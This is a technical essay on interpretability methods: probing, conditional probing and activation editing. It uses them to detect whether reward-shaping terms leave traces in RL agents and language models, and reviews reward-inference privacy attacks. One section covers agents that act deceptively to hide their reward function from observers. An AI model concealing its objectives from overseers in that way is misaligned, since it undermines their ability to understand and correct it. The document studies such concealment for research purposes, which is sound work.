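The right control depends on which shortcut the probe might be using. If lava is most common in the middle of an episode, a lava probe could succeed by tracking the number of steps taken. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) deals with the same problem in chains of reasoning, where a state's position in the chain predicts much of the answer. One of its controls shuffles the true labels among states at the same position, so that only position still helps predict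 them. All 50 of the probes in its main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.284 in AUC for one language model and 0.263 for another. Shuffling labels across the whole data set is a weaker check, because a probe fitted to fully random labels can only score at chance on held-out data, however much it can memorise.

Selectivity also has a weakness. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests a method that extracts parts of speech from a language model with a prompt. The method scored 74.5 per cent on random labels, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. That would make it the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper's explanation is that control tasks assume the activations contain nothing that helps predict random labels. But activations often encode which word is present, and the random label depends on the word.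 Low selectivity may therefore reflect the network as much as the probe, so the measure is safest for comparing different probes on the same activations.

### What the network adds to its input

The observation baseline is the same kind of probe fitted to the agent's raw input. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used it on an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. They tested whether the network encodes, for each square of the board, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it. Probes on the activations did far better than probes on the board. When they gave the probes a three-by-three patch of squares instead of one, the observation baseline improved a lot and the activation probes barely changed. The network had already gathered at each square the information that a probe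 on the board would need to collect from neighbouring squares. The size of the gap therefore also depends on how much of the input the baseline probe receives.

An untrained network is a useful second baseline because even random weights recombine the input, which can make a variable easier for a linear probe to predict. Hewitt and Liang found that a probe on an untrained version of ELMo's upper layers tagged parts of speech with 96.3 per cent accuracy, against 96.6 per cent for the second trained layer. On accuracy alone, training seemed to add almost nothing. But selectivity was 20.6 for the untrained version and 31.4 for the trained layer, which suggests that the probe on the untrained network depended more on recognising individual words.

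Subtracting one probe's score from another's can mislead when the input and the activations hold different parts of the answer. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, solve this by giving the baseline to both probes. One probe receives the baseline input B alone, the other receives B together with the activations h, and the difference estimates

I(h→z | B) = H(z | B) − H(z | B, h)

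z is the variable, and H(z | B) is the uncertainty about z that remains when the best probe in a fixed family, such as all linear probes, is given B. It equals the lowest average of −log₂ p(z) that any probe in the family can achieve, where p(z) is the probability the probe gives to the correct value of z.

Take two variables in a maze. The exit is equally likely to lie in any quarter, which makes 2 bits of uncertainty. The current picture shows whether it is in the upper or lower half, and the activations retain from earlier pictures only whether it is on the left or the right. The other variable is whether lava lies on exactly one side of the agent, where lava on the left and lava on the right each have a probability of one half, independently. The picture contains both facts, but no weighted sum of them separates "exactly one" from "none" and "both". One activation, on the other hand,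 is 1 when exactly one side has lava and 0 otherwise. For linear probes, in bits:

| | Quarter with the exit | Lava on exactly one side |
|---|---|---|
| H(z), no input | 2 | 1 |
| H(z given B), picture only | 1 | 1 |
| H(z given h), activations only | 1 | 0 |
| H(z given B and h), both | 0 | 0 |
| Activation score minus picture score | 0 | 1 |
| Conditional probing | 1 | 1 |

Conditional probing detects what the network adds about the exit, which subtracting separate scores misses. The exit and lava cases still differ, because the network has kept the exit's side from the past but computed the lava variable from what is in view. Mutual information in effect allows every possible function as a probe. By this measure, the network would add 1 bit about the exit and nothing about the lava, because the picture already determines the lava variable. Hewitt and colleagues reject mutual information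 as the goal for this reason.

Conditioning a probe on the input can change the conclusion. On ELMo, part-of-speech probes scored 0.20 bits above the input baseline in the first layer and 0.16 in the second. With conditional probing, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20, so half of the apparent decline between layers came from information that was already in the input.

### The angry human and the robot policies

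*RL agents Implicitly Learning Human Preferences* (Wichers, 2020), an early experiment on reward and activations, compares probes in several of these ways. In its grid world, an agent presses a button to collect apples. If it takes too many, a simulated human gets angry and takes apples back, which reduces the agent's reward. The agent can scare the human off with an electric fence, but using the fence also lowers its reward, so the best strategy is to switch it on just before the human gets angry. Wichers then trained small neural networks, each on only 50 labelled states, to predict whether the human was content, as opposed to angry or scared away.

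| Input to the classifier | AUC |
|---|---|
| Activations of the agent's last hidden layer | 0.93 |
| Best single activation | 0.88 |
| Picture of the environment | 0.80 |
| The agent's action values | 0.79 |
| Activations of an agent with no penalty for lost apples | 0.79 |
| Activations of a network trained to compress and redraw the picture | 0.60 |

Classifiers trained on 50 labels scored 0.93 from the activations of the agent trained with the penalty and 0.80 from the picture. With so few labels, this gap measures how quickly a classifier can learn from each input. The picture shows the human and the apples already taken, so a network with thousands of labels might well have closed the gap. The agent trained without the penalty is more informative about reward shaping. Wichers changed nothing else about its environment, and classifiers did no better from its activations than from the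 picture. Classifiers trained on pictures did about equally well with the penalty (0.80) and without it (0.78), so the states themselves were about equally hard to classify. This is good evidence that the penalty led the network to make the variable behind it more accessible.

The penalty was part of the task, however, and changed what the agent had to do. An agent that loses nothing when the human takes apples has no reason to use the fence, so the two agents would have had different experiences as well as different rewards. The title also claims more than the data support. The classifier predicts whether a simulated figure is angry or frightened, which is a fact about the environment that matters for the agent's reward. Wichers did not edit the activations, so the experiment does not show whether the agent acts on this variable.

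The study by Zhang and colleagues shows why the comparison agent matters so much. The policies they probed had learned by imitation: training rewarded nothing and only adjusted the networks to reproduce recorded actions. The probes' target did involve success. It was 0 throughout a failed attempt, and in a successful one it rose towards 1 as the end approached, in the manner of a discounted reward. Using 311,719 frames from 1,400 attempts, Zhang and colleagues obtained these scores:

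| Source of the features | R², new attempts at known tasks | R², new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 (robot policy) | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| OpenVLA (robot policy) | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| DINOv2 (general image network) | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| CLIP (general image-and-text network) | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Random projection | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Joint positions and other body readings | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Time elapsed | 0.03 | 0.03 |

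A probe can decode value-like information from a network that never received any reward, so finding it in a reward-trained agent doesn't show that it came from the reward. The general image networks, which never learned to control robots, came close to the robot policies, and random projection achieved about three quarters of their score on known tasks. Much of the signal must lie in what the scene looks like.

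Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of states from the same task at the same time step. Their main probe ranked the state with the higher target first in 94 per cent of 4,605 pairs, so task identity and elapsed time are poor explanations for the result. As a control, they randomly swapped the labels within each pair, and accuracy was 50 per cent. Any probe would have scored the same, so this control adds little.

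### Whether the agent acts on the variable

A decodable variable may have no influence on behaviour. To find out, a researcher can edit the activations while the agent is running. If w is the probe's list of weights, the edit is

h′ = h + c · w/‖w‖

where c sets its size. The rest of the network then continues from h′ as usual. Any large push might derail an agent, so the researcher repeats the test with a random direction of the same length. In a layer of 256 activations, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to w, with a typical cosine of about 0.06, and hardly changes what the probe predicts. If both edits alter the agent's actions equally often, the experiment has shown only that the agent is fragile.

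Bush and colleagues tested their Sokoban agent in 200 levels where it could reach the boxes by a short or a long path. They edited its activations to mark the short path as "never step here" and the start of the long path as the way to go. The agent then solved the level by the long path in 90 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the layer edited. When they used random vectors of similar length instead, it did so in 28 to 34 per cent of cases, and the rate varied greatly from one random vector to the next. Without this control, a success rate of 30 per cent might have looked like a modest effect.

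A probe's accuracy is a poor guide to the outcome of such tests. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained an agent with the same architecture and edited it on difficult levels:

| Variable the probe predicts | F1 score of the probe | Edits that changed the action as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in which a box will move | 86.4 | 49.3% |
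| Direction in which the agent will move | 72.3 | 7.1% |
| Which box comes next | 74.2 | 5.5% |
| Which target comes next | 54.3 | 4.6% |

F1 combines a probe's rates of false alarms and misses, and 100 is perfect. The agent's own direction is essentially the variable that Bush and colleagues used with over 90 per cent success, but they used hand-made levels and repeated their edits along a whole route. How strongly a variable seems to drive behaviour therefore depends on the situation and the edit. The box figure rises to 82.5 per cent if a change to any of the three alternative directions counts as a success, because the agent tended to resist pushes that would have left a box stuck.

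An edit that doesn't change an agent's behavior is weak evidence that the agent ignores the edited variable. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that they edited the activations at only one square, while activations elsewhere still encoded the old plan. When Bhardwaj and colleagues added progress to the first layer of π0.5, the probes on every later layer showed no change, so the edit may never have reached the part of the network that selects movements.

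The probe's direction can also be the wrong one to edit. A probe gives weight to whatever helps prediction, including features the network doesn't use. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) split a language model's activations into 16,384 features. They ranked the features by how closely they aligned with a probe for truth, and separately by how sensitive the model's true-or-false answers were to them. The top features on the two lists overlapped by about 12 per cent. Removing features near the top of both lists flipped up to 27 per cent of the answers. Removing an equal number near the top of only the probe list flipped 6 per cent, and removing random features flipped 1 per cent.

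In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in language models acting as agents. Three models searched for a goal on a five-by-five grid, where they could see only adjacent squares, and shopped on a simulated website. On the grid, the value of a move was minus the shortest remaining distance to the goal on the part of the map seen so far. A linear probe fitted on 1,200 maps predicted this value for all four moves. On new maps, the probe ranked the best move first while the model chose a worse one in 34 to 58 per cent of decisions, depending on the model. The model chose the best move while the probe ranked a worse one first in less than 2 per cent. In the shopping task, the corresponding figures were 40 to 44 per cent and 8 to 13 per cent.

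Some of this asymmetry comes from the method, because the probe was fitted to the right answers for 1,200 maps and the models had no such training. Luo and colleagues also report that the known map itself can be decoded almost perfectly, so the probe may be calculating part of the distance itself. In response, they show that the probe still ranks moves correctly where a detour is necessary and straight-line distance is misleading, which rules out the simplest shortcut. Comparing this probe with a linear probe fitted to a plain list of the known squares would be a stricter test.

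Luo and colleagues' editing experiments make the gap more convincing. Pushing activations along the probe's direction had little effect on the models' preferences at the natural scale and inconsistent effects at a larger one. They then learned a different direction from pairs of situations that differed in value, such as the same grid with a square free or blocked. Edits along this direction shifted preferences more consistently in the later layers, while random edits of the same size and edits learned from shuffled pairs did not. Using the probe to pick a move and the new direction to promote it raised one model's success rate on the grid from 14 to 30 per cent, though the controller also replaced moves into known obstacles, which may account for part of the gain. "Not used" in the title is a little too strong, because the models' choices can depend on value-related activations. However,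 the information a probe can extract doesn't reliably determine what the models do.

Zhang and colleagues used their probe outside the policy, to help choose among its proposed actions. At each decision, π0.5 proposed 16 short sequences of movements, a simulator played them out, and a selector chose one based partly on the probe's score. Success at pushing a plate rose to 44.3 per cent, from 33.7 per cent with random choice among the proposals and 26.7 per cent with the policy's ordinary output. The gain did not come from the probe alone, because the selector gave priority to sequences that succeeded in the simulator and otherwise added the simulator's reward to the probe's score. The result also does not show whether the policy itself acts on the information the probe reads, because the selector chose the movements.

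### When a probe fails

A network can encode a variable even when a linear probe does little better than its baselines. The best-known example comes from the board game Othello. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a language model only on lists of legal moves, then tried to decode from it whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20 per cent of squares wrong, not much better than the 27 per cent or so on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer got only 1.7 per cent wrong at the best layer, compared with about 26 per cent on the untrained network. Edits guided by these nonlinear probes also changed which moves the model predicted, in line with the altered board.

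Less than a year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg showed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) that a linear probe was enough. When they relabelled the squares as "mine", "yours" and "empty" from the point of view of the player to move, linear accuracy rose from about 75 per cent to 99.6 per cent. A disc is black if it is mine and I am playing black, or if it is yours and I am playing white. This has the same form as lava on exactly one side, which no weighted sum can express. The earlier linear probes failed because they were trained on a different variable from the one the network used. Similarly, a maze agent that turns and walks forward could encode "lava ahead", and a linear probe could then fail to find "lava to the north".

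The Othello case supports trying nonlinear probes, but it also illustrates their main risk. The nonlinear probe probably did the last step of the computation itself, combining "mine" and "yours" with whose turn it was. Comparison with an untrained network cannot detect this, because the probe needs the trained network's intermediate results to do that step. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks give some idea of how much a probe can do alone, and are a reason to prefer the smallest nonlinear probe that keeps its accuracy.

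A nonlinear probe can sometimes make a linear probe's negative result more believable. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) examines whether reinforcement learning improved a language model's representation of board positions. Linear probes for the strategic situation had an AUC of 0.686 before training and 0.684 after it, while nonlinear probes had 0.75 and 0.73. The nonlinear probes recovered slightly more information, but they gave no sign that training had added information that the linear probes missed.

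Probe results can also differ between training runs. In the modular-division experiment by Saurez and colleagues, the linear probe failed in some runs and succeeded in others, depending on whether the network had arranged its numbers in a circular pattern. The nonlinear output stage could work with either arrangement. If one of those runs had included a shaping term, a difference between two random seeds could have been mistaken for a trace of shaping. Comparisons of shaped and unshaped agents therefore need several seeds of each.

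The only way to prove strictly that a layer does not encode a variable is to show that changing only that variable in the input leaves the layer's activations exactly the same, so that no probe on that layer can detect the change. This rarely happens in real networks. Otherwise, a failed probe shows only that one family of probes did not find the variable in one layer on one data set. The failure is stronger evidence of absence if the same probe succeeds on a network deliberately trained to encode the variable.

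## How to measure the leakage of designer knowledge

A researcher can estimate what a shaping term added to a network by probing agents trained with the term and agents trained without it, then subtracting the second score from the first. The design proposed here extends that subtraction and is assembled from existing methods. The closest published experiments each cover only part of it.

### Three groups of agents

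For the lava penalty, the researcher trains three groups of agents in the same mazes, with several random seeds in each group. The shaped agents receive the designer's full reward formula, and the matched unshaped agents receive the formula without the lava penalty. The placebo agents receive a penalty of equal size and frequency tied to a variable irrelevant to the task. For instance, the mazes could contain striped floor tiles that are as common as lava, and the placebo agents could lose 0.05 for each step that ends next to one. All three groups see the stripes, so their inputs match.

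The unshaped agents are needed because networks often encode information that their training task doesn't require. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Some networks were trained only on past-tense sentences, so tense could not help them, while a comparison set was trained on the same number of ordinary sentences. On a test where guessing scores 50 per cent, probes for tense reached 82.2 per cent on the simplest past-tense network and 82.4 per cent on its counterpart. Across four kinds of network and three grammatical properties, probes on the comparison set never scored more than 2.7 points higher. Much of the information came from pretrained word vectors. When the simplest network started with random word vectors instead, its score for tense fell from 83.7 to 60.1 per cent. An agent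 built on a language model inherits far more than word vectors from pretraining, so its unshaped match has to start from the same pretrained weights.

The measured leakage can depend heavily on which unshaped agent is used for comparison. In the two memory tasks on which Allchin tested shaping, agents steer a hidden counter into a winning state by adding symbols to a partly random sequence. One counter tracks odd and even, and the other tracks remainders after division by three. The shaped agents had probe leads of 30 and 35 points. Allchin also trained unshaped agents in four ways, combining two training algorithms with two schemes for crediting reward to earlier actions. Depending on which unshaped agent's score is subtracted, the leakage ranges from 10 to 29 points on the first task and from 1 to 33 points on the second. Only an unshaped agent with the same algorithm, settings and training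 budget as the shaped one gives the right figure.

The placebo deals with a different problem, which is that an extra reward can change a network whatever it is tied to. Lyle and Rowland (2021), in *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics*, analyse a model in which the predicted values are V = Φw. Φ holds the features that the network computes for each state, and w holds the weights that turn features into a value. Training changes the features at the rate

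dΦ/dt = α(r + γPV − V)wᵀ

where α is a learning rate, r the expected rewards and P the transition probabilities. If rewards are rare, the network can fit them by shrinking w towards zero, and the features then almost stop changing. In Atari games, agents did well when they also had to predict random reward-like signals, a remedy that Lyle and Rowland propose for sparse rewards. *The Value-Improvement Path* (2020) notes that such predictions force a network to capture information largely unrelated to its main task. A frequent penalty of any kind might therefore improve how an agent represents its surroundings, lava included, especially where the rest of its reward is sparse.

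Recent results from language models suggest that each starting network needs its own placebo group. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of how noisy grading affects training, random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH-500 benchmark by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Without the random-reward run, researchers could easily have credited the whole gain to the content of the rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and researchers still disagree about why. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), two checkpoints of OLMo-2 were trained on identical stored answers with identical random rewards but ended up with different results.

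Schulz (2026), in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, gives some reason not to assign the placebo penalties at random. Schulz trained pairs of identical copies of a small language model. One copy's rewards depended on its own answers, and the other got the same rewards in the same order whatever it answered. The first copy later learned a new task faster in all eight pairs, while the second learned about as fast as copies that had no reward training. Schulz ran no probes, so the parallel is loose, but the result suggests that random penalties may affect a network less than penalties it can learn to avoid. Putting the penalties on striped tiles lets the placebo agents learn to avoid them by taking detours.

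As a cross-check, the researcher can probe both groups of agents for both variables. If the lava-penalty agents encode lava better and the stripe-penalty agents encode stripes better, a general improvement can't explain the results.

### A worked example

Every network then processes the same recorded episodes, which should come in equal shares from the three groups and from random play. A network with memory has to process each episode from the start. The choice of episodes can change the result. With Allchin's counter for remainders after division by five, the probe achieved 0.48 of the possible improvement over the majority-class baseline on the agents' own episodes, but 0.26 on random play.

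In the invented figures below, half of the test states are next to lava. Suppose lava and some harmless red floor differ only in texture, so a linear probe on the raw picture does only moderately well.

| Source of the prediction | Accuracy (invented) |
|---|---|
| Majority-class baseline | 50% |
| Raw picture | 78% |
| Activations of unshaped agents | 80% |
| Activations of placebo agents | 81% |
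| Activations of shaped agents | 91% |

The probe scores 41 points above chance on the shaped agents, and 11 of those points are leakage, measured as the shaped score minus the unshaped score. The picture alone accounts for 28 of the other points, and training on the rest of the reward adds 2. A placebo penalty for something irrelevant accounts for about 1 point of the leakage, which leaves about 10 attributable to the lava penalty in particular. A researcher who probed only the shaped agents could report the 41-point score but not this breakdown.

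Accuracy compresses differences near its ceiling. If the unshaped agents had scored 97 per cent, the leakage could not have exceeded 3 points however much the penalty had changed the network. Bits are a better unit. With z for the variable, h for a network's activations and B for the observation, the two versions of the measure are

raw leakage = H(z | h_unshaped) − H(z | h_shaped)

conditional leakage = H(z | B, h_unshaped) − H(z | B, h_shaped)

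where H is the uncertainty that the best linear probe leaves, as in conditional probing. The score of the picture on its own appears in neither formula. It is the same for both groups, because they share one set of states, and so it cancels. It is still needed for interpreting the result.

### Constructed and kept variables

A shaping term can raise a probe's score by leading the network to construct a variable that no linear probe could read from the input. It can also raise the score by leading the network to keep a variable that was already easy to read from the input but that it would otherwise have discarded.

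Networks normally discard some information during training. *What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) used pictures of large letters made up of small letters. A linear decoder could identify either letter from one layer of an untrained network with over 60 per cent accuracy, where chance was 4.3 per cent. Training the network to name one of the letters made that letter easier to decode and the other harder, though the decoder still identified the other letter with better than chance accuracy. An unshaped maze agent might likewise lose some of the information about lava in its picture.

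Three small cases show why the measure needs both versions. The last two reuse the variables from the earlier example of conditional probing. The figures are in bits and assume ideal linear probes.

| | Lava to the left, visible in the picture | Lava on exactly one side | Quarter of the maze with the exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the unshaped network holds | Nothing | Nothing | Upper or lower half |
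| What the shaped network holds | The variable | The variable | Left or right half |
| H(z given B), picture only | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Raw leakage | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Conditional leakage | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the first case, the shaped network has kept a variable that can be read from the picture. Conditional leakage misses this because its probe also receives the picture and can get the variable from there. In the second case, the network has constructed the variable, and both raw and conditional leakage detect it. In the last case, the unshaped network holds only the half of the variable that the picture shows, while the shaped network holds the other half. Raw leakage misses this change because each network holds one bit.

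The worked example suggests that the shaped agents constructed at least some of the information, because their 91 per cent is well above the picture's 78. If the picture had scored 95, the same gap between 80 and 91 would more likely mean that the penalty had preserved information.

Correlated variables complicate this. When Hermann and Lampinen trained a network on data in which colour and shape both determined the right label, it favoured colour, and in some layers shape became harder to decode than before training. Similarly, if lava in the maze always glowed, the penalty might strengthen the network's encoding of the glow and weaken its encoding of the lava's texture. A probe for texture would then show negative leakage even though the penalty had left a clear trace, so it is worth also probing for variables that obviously correlate with the target.

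### Varying the term, the skill and the experience

If the penalty causes the leakage, the leakage should shrink to zero as the penalty does. The researcher can test this by training groups at several weights, say 0, 0.01, 0.025, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, with matching placebo groups. Leakage may not keep rising with the penalty, since agents under a very large penalty may stay so far from lava that they gather little experience of it. The researcher can also train a group with a bonus of 0.05 for standing next to lava. Tracking lava is as useful under this bonus as under the penalty, so equal leakage under both would suggest that the probe detects the variable rather than the designer's view of it.

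Small changes in penalty weight can also separate leakage from behaviour. In mazes where the only choice is whether to walk extra steps to avoid a single step next to lava, penalties of 0.045, 0.055 and the original 0.05 all justify four extra steps but not six, so the optimal routes are the same. Any difference in leakage between agents trained with these penalties could not come from a difference in optimal behaviour.

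Differences in skill are more likely to confuse the results. When Allchin trained one set of unshaped agents five times as long on the division-by-three task, their return rose from 0.51 to 0.95 of the best possible. The probe's lead over the majority class rose from 2 to 34 points, even though the reward was unchanged. A shaped agent that only learned faster would show the same pattern. The researcher can compare the groups at equal training time, then again at equal success on the original task, using earlier checkpoints of whichever group learned faster. But the second comparison would remove a real effect of the lava penalty if the penalty helped agents survive and surviving taught them about lava.

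The groups also learn from different states. To remove that difference, the researcher can store one agent's experience and train new networks on it, computing the rewards with the penalty for some and without it for others. Schulz's second experiment was similar. Both copies in a pair trained on the same prewritten answers in the same order and received the same number of rewards, but the rewards followed a particular sequence of answers for only one copy. That copy again learned a new task faster.

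Schulz recounts an experiment by Ostrovski and colleagues in which a passive agent failed to learn a task from stored data, though an active agent had learned it from exactly the same data. A comparison on stored data is therefore best used as a supplement to one under ordinary training. If leakage is much smaller on stored data, and the networks have learned the task, the states the agents visited probably account for much of the difference.

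### Layers, seeds and the number of observations

Repeating the measurement at every layer shows where the groups diverge. Probes may detect lava equally well in the early layers of all three groups. If the unshaped networks lose that information in later layers and the shaped ones don't, the shaping term has preserved a variable. If the shaped networks' score in later layers exceeds the score from the raw image, they have constructed a feature that the probe couldn't read from the image itself. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) used probes on a six-layer sequence model to detect the hidden subgoals behind recorded behaviour in a grid world. Their accuracy jumped from 30 to about 50 per cent roughly halfway through the layers. The probes did worse on versions of the model trained beyond 100,000 steps, so the layer profile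 also depends on the amount of training.

Raw and conditional profiles can differ in shape, as they did for ELMo. Hewitt and colleagues found the same pattern for parts of speech across the twelve layers of RoBERTa, another language model. A raw profile of a maze agent could likewise fall just because later layers drop information that is already in the picture.

A researcher who reports only the layer with the largest gap will tend to find leakage where there is none, because the largest of eight noisy differences is usually above zero. Choosing the layer on one set of agents and measuring the gap on another avoids this.

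The trained agent is the unit of replication. Suppose each probe is tested on 10,000 independent states, and the scores are 80 and 91 per cent. Treating states as the observations gives the 11-point gap a standard error of about half a point. But if scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 6 points and each group has five agents, the standard error is √(36/5 + 36/5), or about 3.8 points, and more test states would hardly reduce it. Such variation is realistic. On the division-by-five task, Allchin's unshaped agents beat the majority class by 24 points on average over five seeds, with a 95 per cent interval of about 16 points either way.

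It helps to pair the agents by giving each shaped agent the same initial weights and sequence of mazes as one unshaped agent and one placebo agent. Schulz treats each pair as one observation and tests the differences by flipping their signs in every possible combination. With n pairs, the smallest two-sided p-value this test can give is 2/2ⁿ. Five pairs can't reach the usual threshold of 0.05, since their minimum is 0.0625. The minimum for eight pairs is 0.0078, which is the value Schulz reports.

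### Guessing which reward an agent had

Probe scores measure how well a variable in the maze can be read from the network. A more direct test of leakage is whether someone can tell from a finished network which reward formula was used to train it. The researcher trains perhaps 200 agents, half of them with the lava penalty, then fits a classifier on some of the networks to predict which had the penalty and tests it on the rest.

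The method comes from privacy research. In *How You Act Tells a Lot*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2019) tried to identify which version of a simulated robot or road a policy had trained on. They trained policies on each version with 32 random seeds, using 8 to fit a linear classifier and the rest to test it. The classifier's inputs were the mean and variance of each policy's reward in every candidate environment. It identified the correct version 81 per cent of the time for a hopping robot with six candidates and 94 per cent of the time for a car simulator with five. Splitting by seed matters because a classifier tested on new episodes from the agents it was fitted on could succeed by recognising those agents.

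A classifier that uses activations needs inputs that are comparable across networks, such as each agent's probe scores by layer, or how similar its activations are for each pair of shared states. Raw activations aren't comparable, because the 17th number in one network's layer has no fixed relation to the 17th in another's.

Its accuracy translates into bits. If half of the agents had the penalty and the classifier is right 90 per cent of the time, the networks carry at least

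1 + 0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.53 bits

about whether their reward included it, out of a possible 1. The classifier can use any difference at all, though, including skill. Adding the placebo agents as another class helps here. If the classifier separates placebo from unshaped agents just as easily, it may be detecting extra reward in general.

### What behaviour alone reveals

Pan and colleagues did all of this without access to weights or activations. Their better-known attack recovered floor plans. The target was an agent trained to convergence on a single seven-by-seven map, which it sensed through its distance to obstacles in eight directions. The attacker knew the reward function and could query the agent's actions. A genetic algorithm generated maps, obtained a policy for each, and scored each map by how closely its policy matched the target's choices, then recombined the best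 maps. Over 20 floor plans, the attack labelled 95.83 per cent of squares correctly when the attacker could see the agent's action probabilities, and 89.55 per cent when it could see only the chosen action. Random search labelled 68.55 and 61.31 per cent correctly.

The attack worked because each agent had memorised one map. Pan and colleagues expect it to be almost impossible against an agent that has learned to navigate in general, like the maze agent here. They also used a known reward to recover the environment, whereas looking for a shaping term means trying to recover part of the reward.

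In *How Private Is Your RL Policy?*, Prakash, Paruchuri and colleagues (2021) tried to reconstruct the reward using inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour. They searched for the simplest reward that made the observed policy optimal by a wide margin. The policies came from eight training methods that add noise to protect private data, tested on 24 small ice-crossing mazes at nine levels of privacy, including none. Relaxing the privacy setting did not bring the reconstructed rewards closer to the true ones. Policies from value iteration, which computes exact values for each state, revealed the most about the reward, and those from deep Q-networks revealed the least, at similar levels of performance.

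Prakash and colleagues conclude that the noise does not protect the reward. But the curve could also be flat because many rewards fit the same policy. If that ambiguity causes most of the reconstruction error, removing the noise would make little difference. They compared their results with those from a policy trained without noise. Reconstructing rewards from random policies would have shown how much of the true reward the method recovers at all, much as a majority-class baseline does for a probe.

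A survey of security and privacy in reinforcement learning by Lei, Ye and colleagues (2023) gives genetic search and inverse reinforcement learning as the representative privacy attacks. Later work strengthened the case for the second. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs through Deception*, studied agents that hide their reward by acting as randomly as possible while still earning a set minimum. They prove that such an agent is soft-optimal for a rescaled version of its reward, so an observer who knows its exact behaviour can recover a reward that ranks all policies in the true order, unless the agent acts completely at random. By this result, the randomness would not hide the lava penalty. In three of their environments, ten demonstrations were enough to find a policy nearly as good as the best one.

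Chirra and colleagues also criticise the noise-based methods, but these methods do better in their table than their text suggests. With the noise-based method they tested, the observer's inferred reward had a correlation of 0.09 to 0.31 with the true reward. With the better version of their alternative, which deliberately visits misleading states, the correlation was only slightly lower, at 0.03 to 0.30. Their stronger objection is that adding noise makes performance unpredictable.

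In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) compare a language model's responses before and after training on human feedback. They train a separate network to pick out the "after" response from a group of "before" responses to the same prompt, and treat its score as the reconstructed reward. The scores correlated at 0.89 or higher with the known rewards in every configuration. They acknowledge that other rewards could explain the same change in behaviour.

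Their starting formula suggests a behavioural version of the leakage measure. It describes the trained model as π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) exp(R(x,y)/β), where π₀ is the model before training, x the prompt, y the response, R the reward and β a constant that limits how far training moves the model. If one model trains on R and its twin on R plus a shaping term F, dividing the two formulas gives

F(x,y) = β log[π_shaped(y|x) / π_unshaped(y|x)] + a constant for each prompt

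So if both models reached this ideal, we could compute the shaping term from their response probabilities alone, up to that constant. Real training does not fully reach it. As with probes, a placebo model would help show how much of the ratio is specific to the shaping term.

### What activations add

Behaviour reveals so much that researchers need a good reason to give a probe the extra access it requires. Allchin offers some evidence that such a reason exists. On nine tasks, agents fell clearly short of the best possible return in much the same way, but the probe beat the majority-class baseline by anywhere from 3 to 65 points. Some of these agents had failed to encode the state, while others encoded it and still acted badly. Total reward could not distinguish the two groups, although the agents' full action probabilities might have.

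Schulz found something similar in weights. On two of the four answer sequences the new task could require, the copies that had controlled their rewards started out behind their twins but then learned faster. Before that training began, a linear approximation built from each copy's weights predicted which twin would learn faster and by how much.

The leakage measure can include this comparison by treating behaviour as another baseline. Let a be the agent's action probabilities in a state. The activations then add

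H(z | B, a) − H(z | B, a, h)

and the researcher subtracts the unshaped agents' figure from the shaped agents'. The first term no longer cancels, because the two groups act differently. The classifier that guesses rewards allows a parallel test: fit it once on behaviour alone and once with probe scores added, then compare the two on new agents.

The lava penalty may well show little gain on this test, because it changes which routes agents take. The distance bonus, in its exact potential-based form, is the better candidate, because a soft-optimal agent's choices contain no information about it. If the baseline already included behaviour and shaped agents encoded distance to the exit better than both their matched twins and the placebo group, the probe would have found a trace that no attack on the policy could recover.

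## How the network changes when the reward or the training objective changes

Allchin's memory tasks come closest to a direct test. Some of the agents received a potential-based reward term, and a probe then measured what their networks encoded. The experiment has no placebo group and no closely matched pairs of agents. But the tasks are small enough to work out the whole potential by hand, and doing so changes the interpretation of the main result.

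### Steering a hidden counter

In the parity task, each episode builds a string of 0s and 1s. Half of the time the agent picks the next symbol, and otherwise the environment adds one at random. The agent gets a reward of 1 if the finished string has an even number of 1s, and nothing otherwise. It sees the symbols, the number of steps left and whether the current step is its own. The hidden state is whether the count of 1s so far is odd or even. The agent is never shown this, though it could work it out from the symbols, and the experimenter knows it at every step.

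Suppose the string so far is 01101 and the agent controls the last step. The string has an odd number of 1s, so the agent should add a 1, but it can only guess if it has not tracked whether that number is odd or even.

Let V(q,r) be the best achievable chance of winning from state q with r steps left. At the end it is 1 or 0. Before that,

V(q,r) = ½ max_a V(q_a, r−1) + ½ mean_a V(q_a, r−1)

where q_a is the state that follows symbol a. The maximum covers the case in which the agent picks the symbol, and the mean covers the random case. Allchin used this value as the potential Φ for the shaped agents. The other shaped task treats the string as a binary number, which wins if it is divisible by three. The formula gives these potentials:

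| Steps left | Parity: even | Parity: odd | By three: remainder 0 | Remainder 1 | Remainder 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
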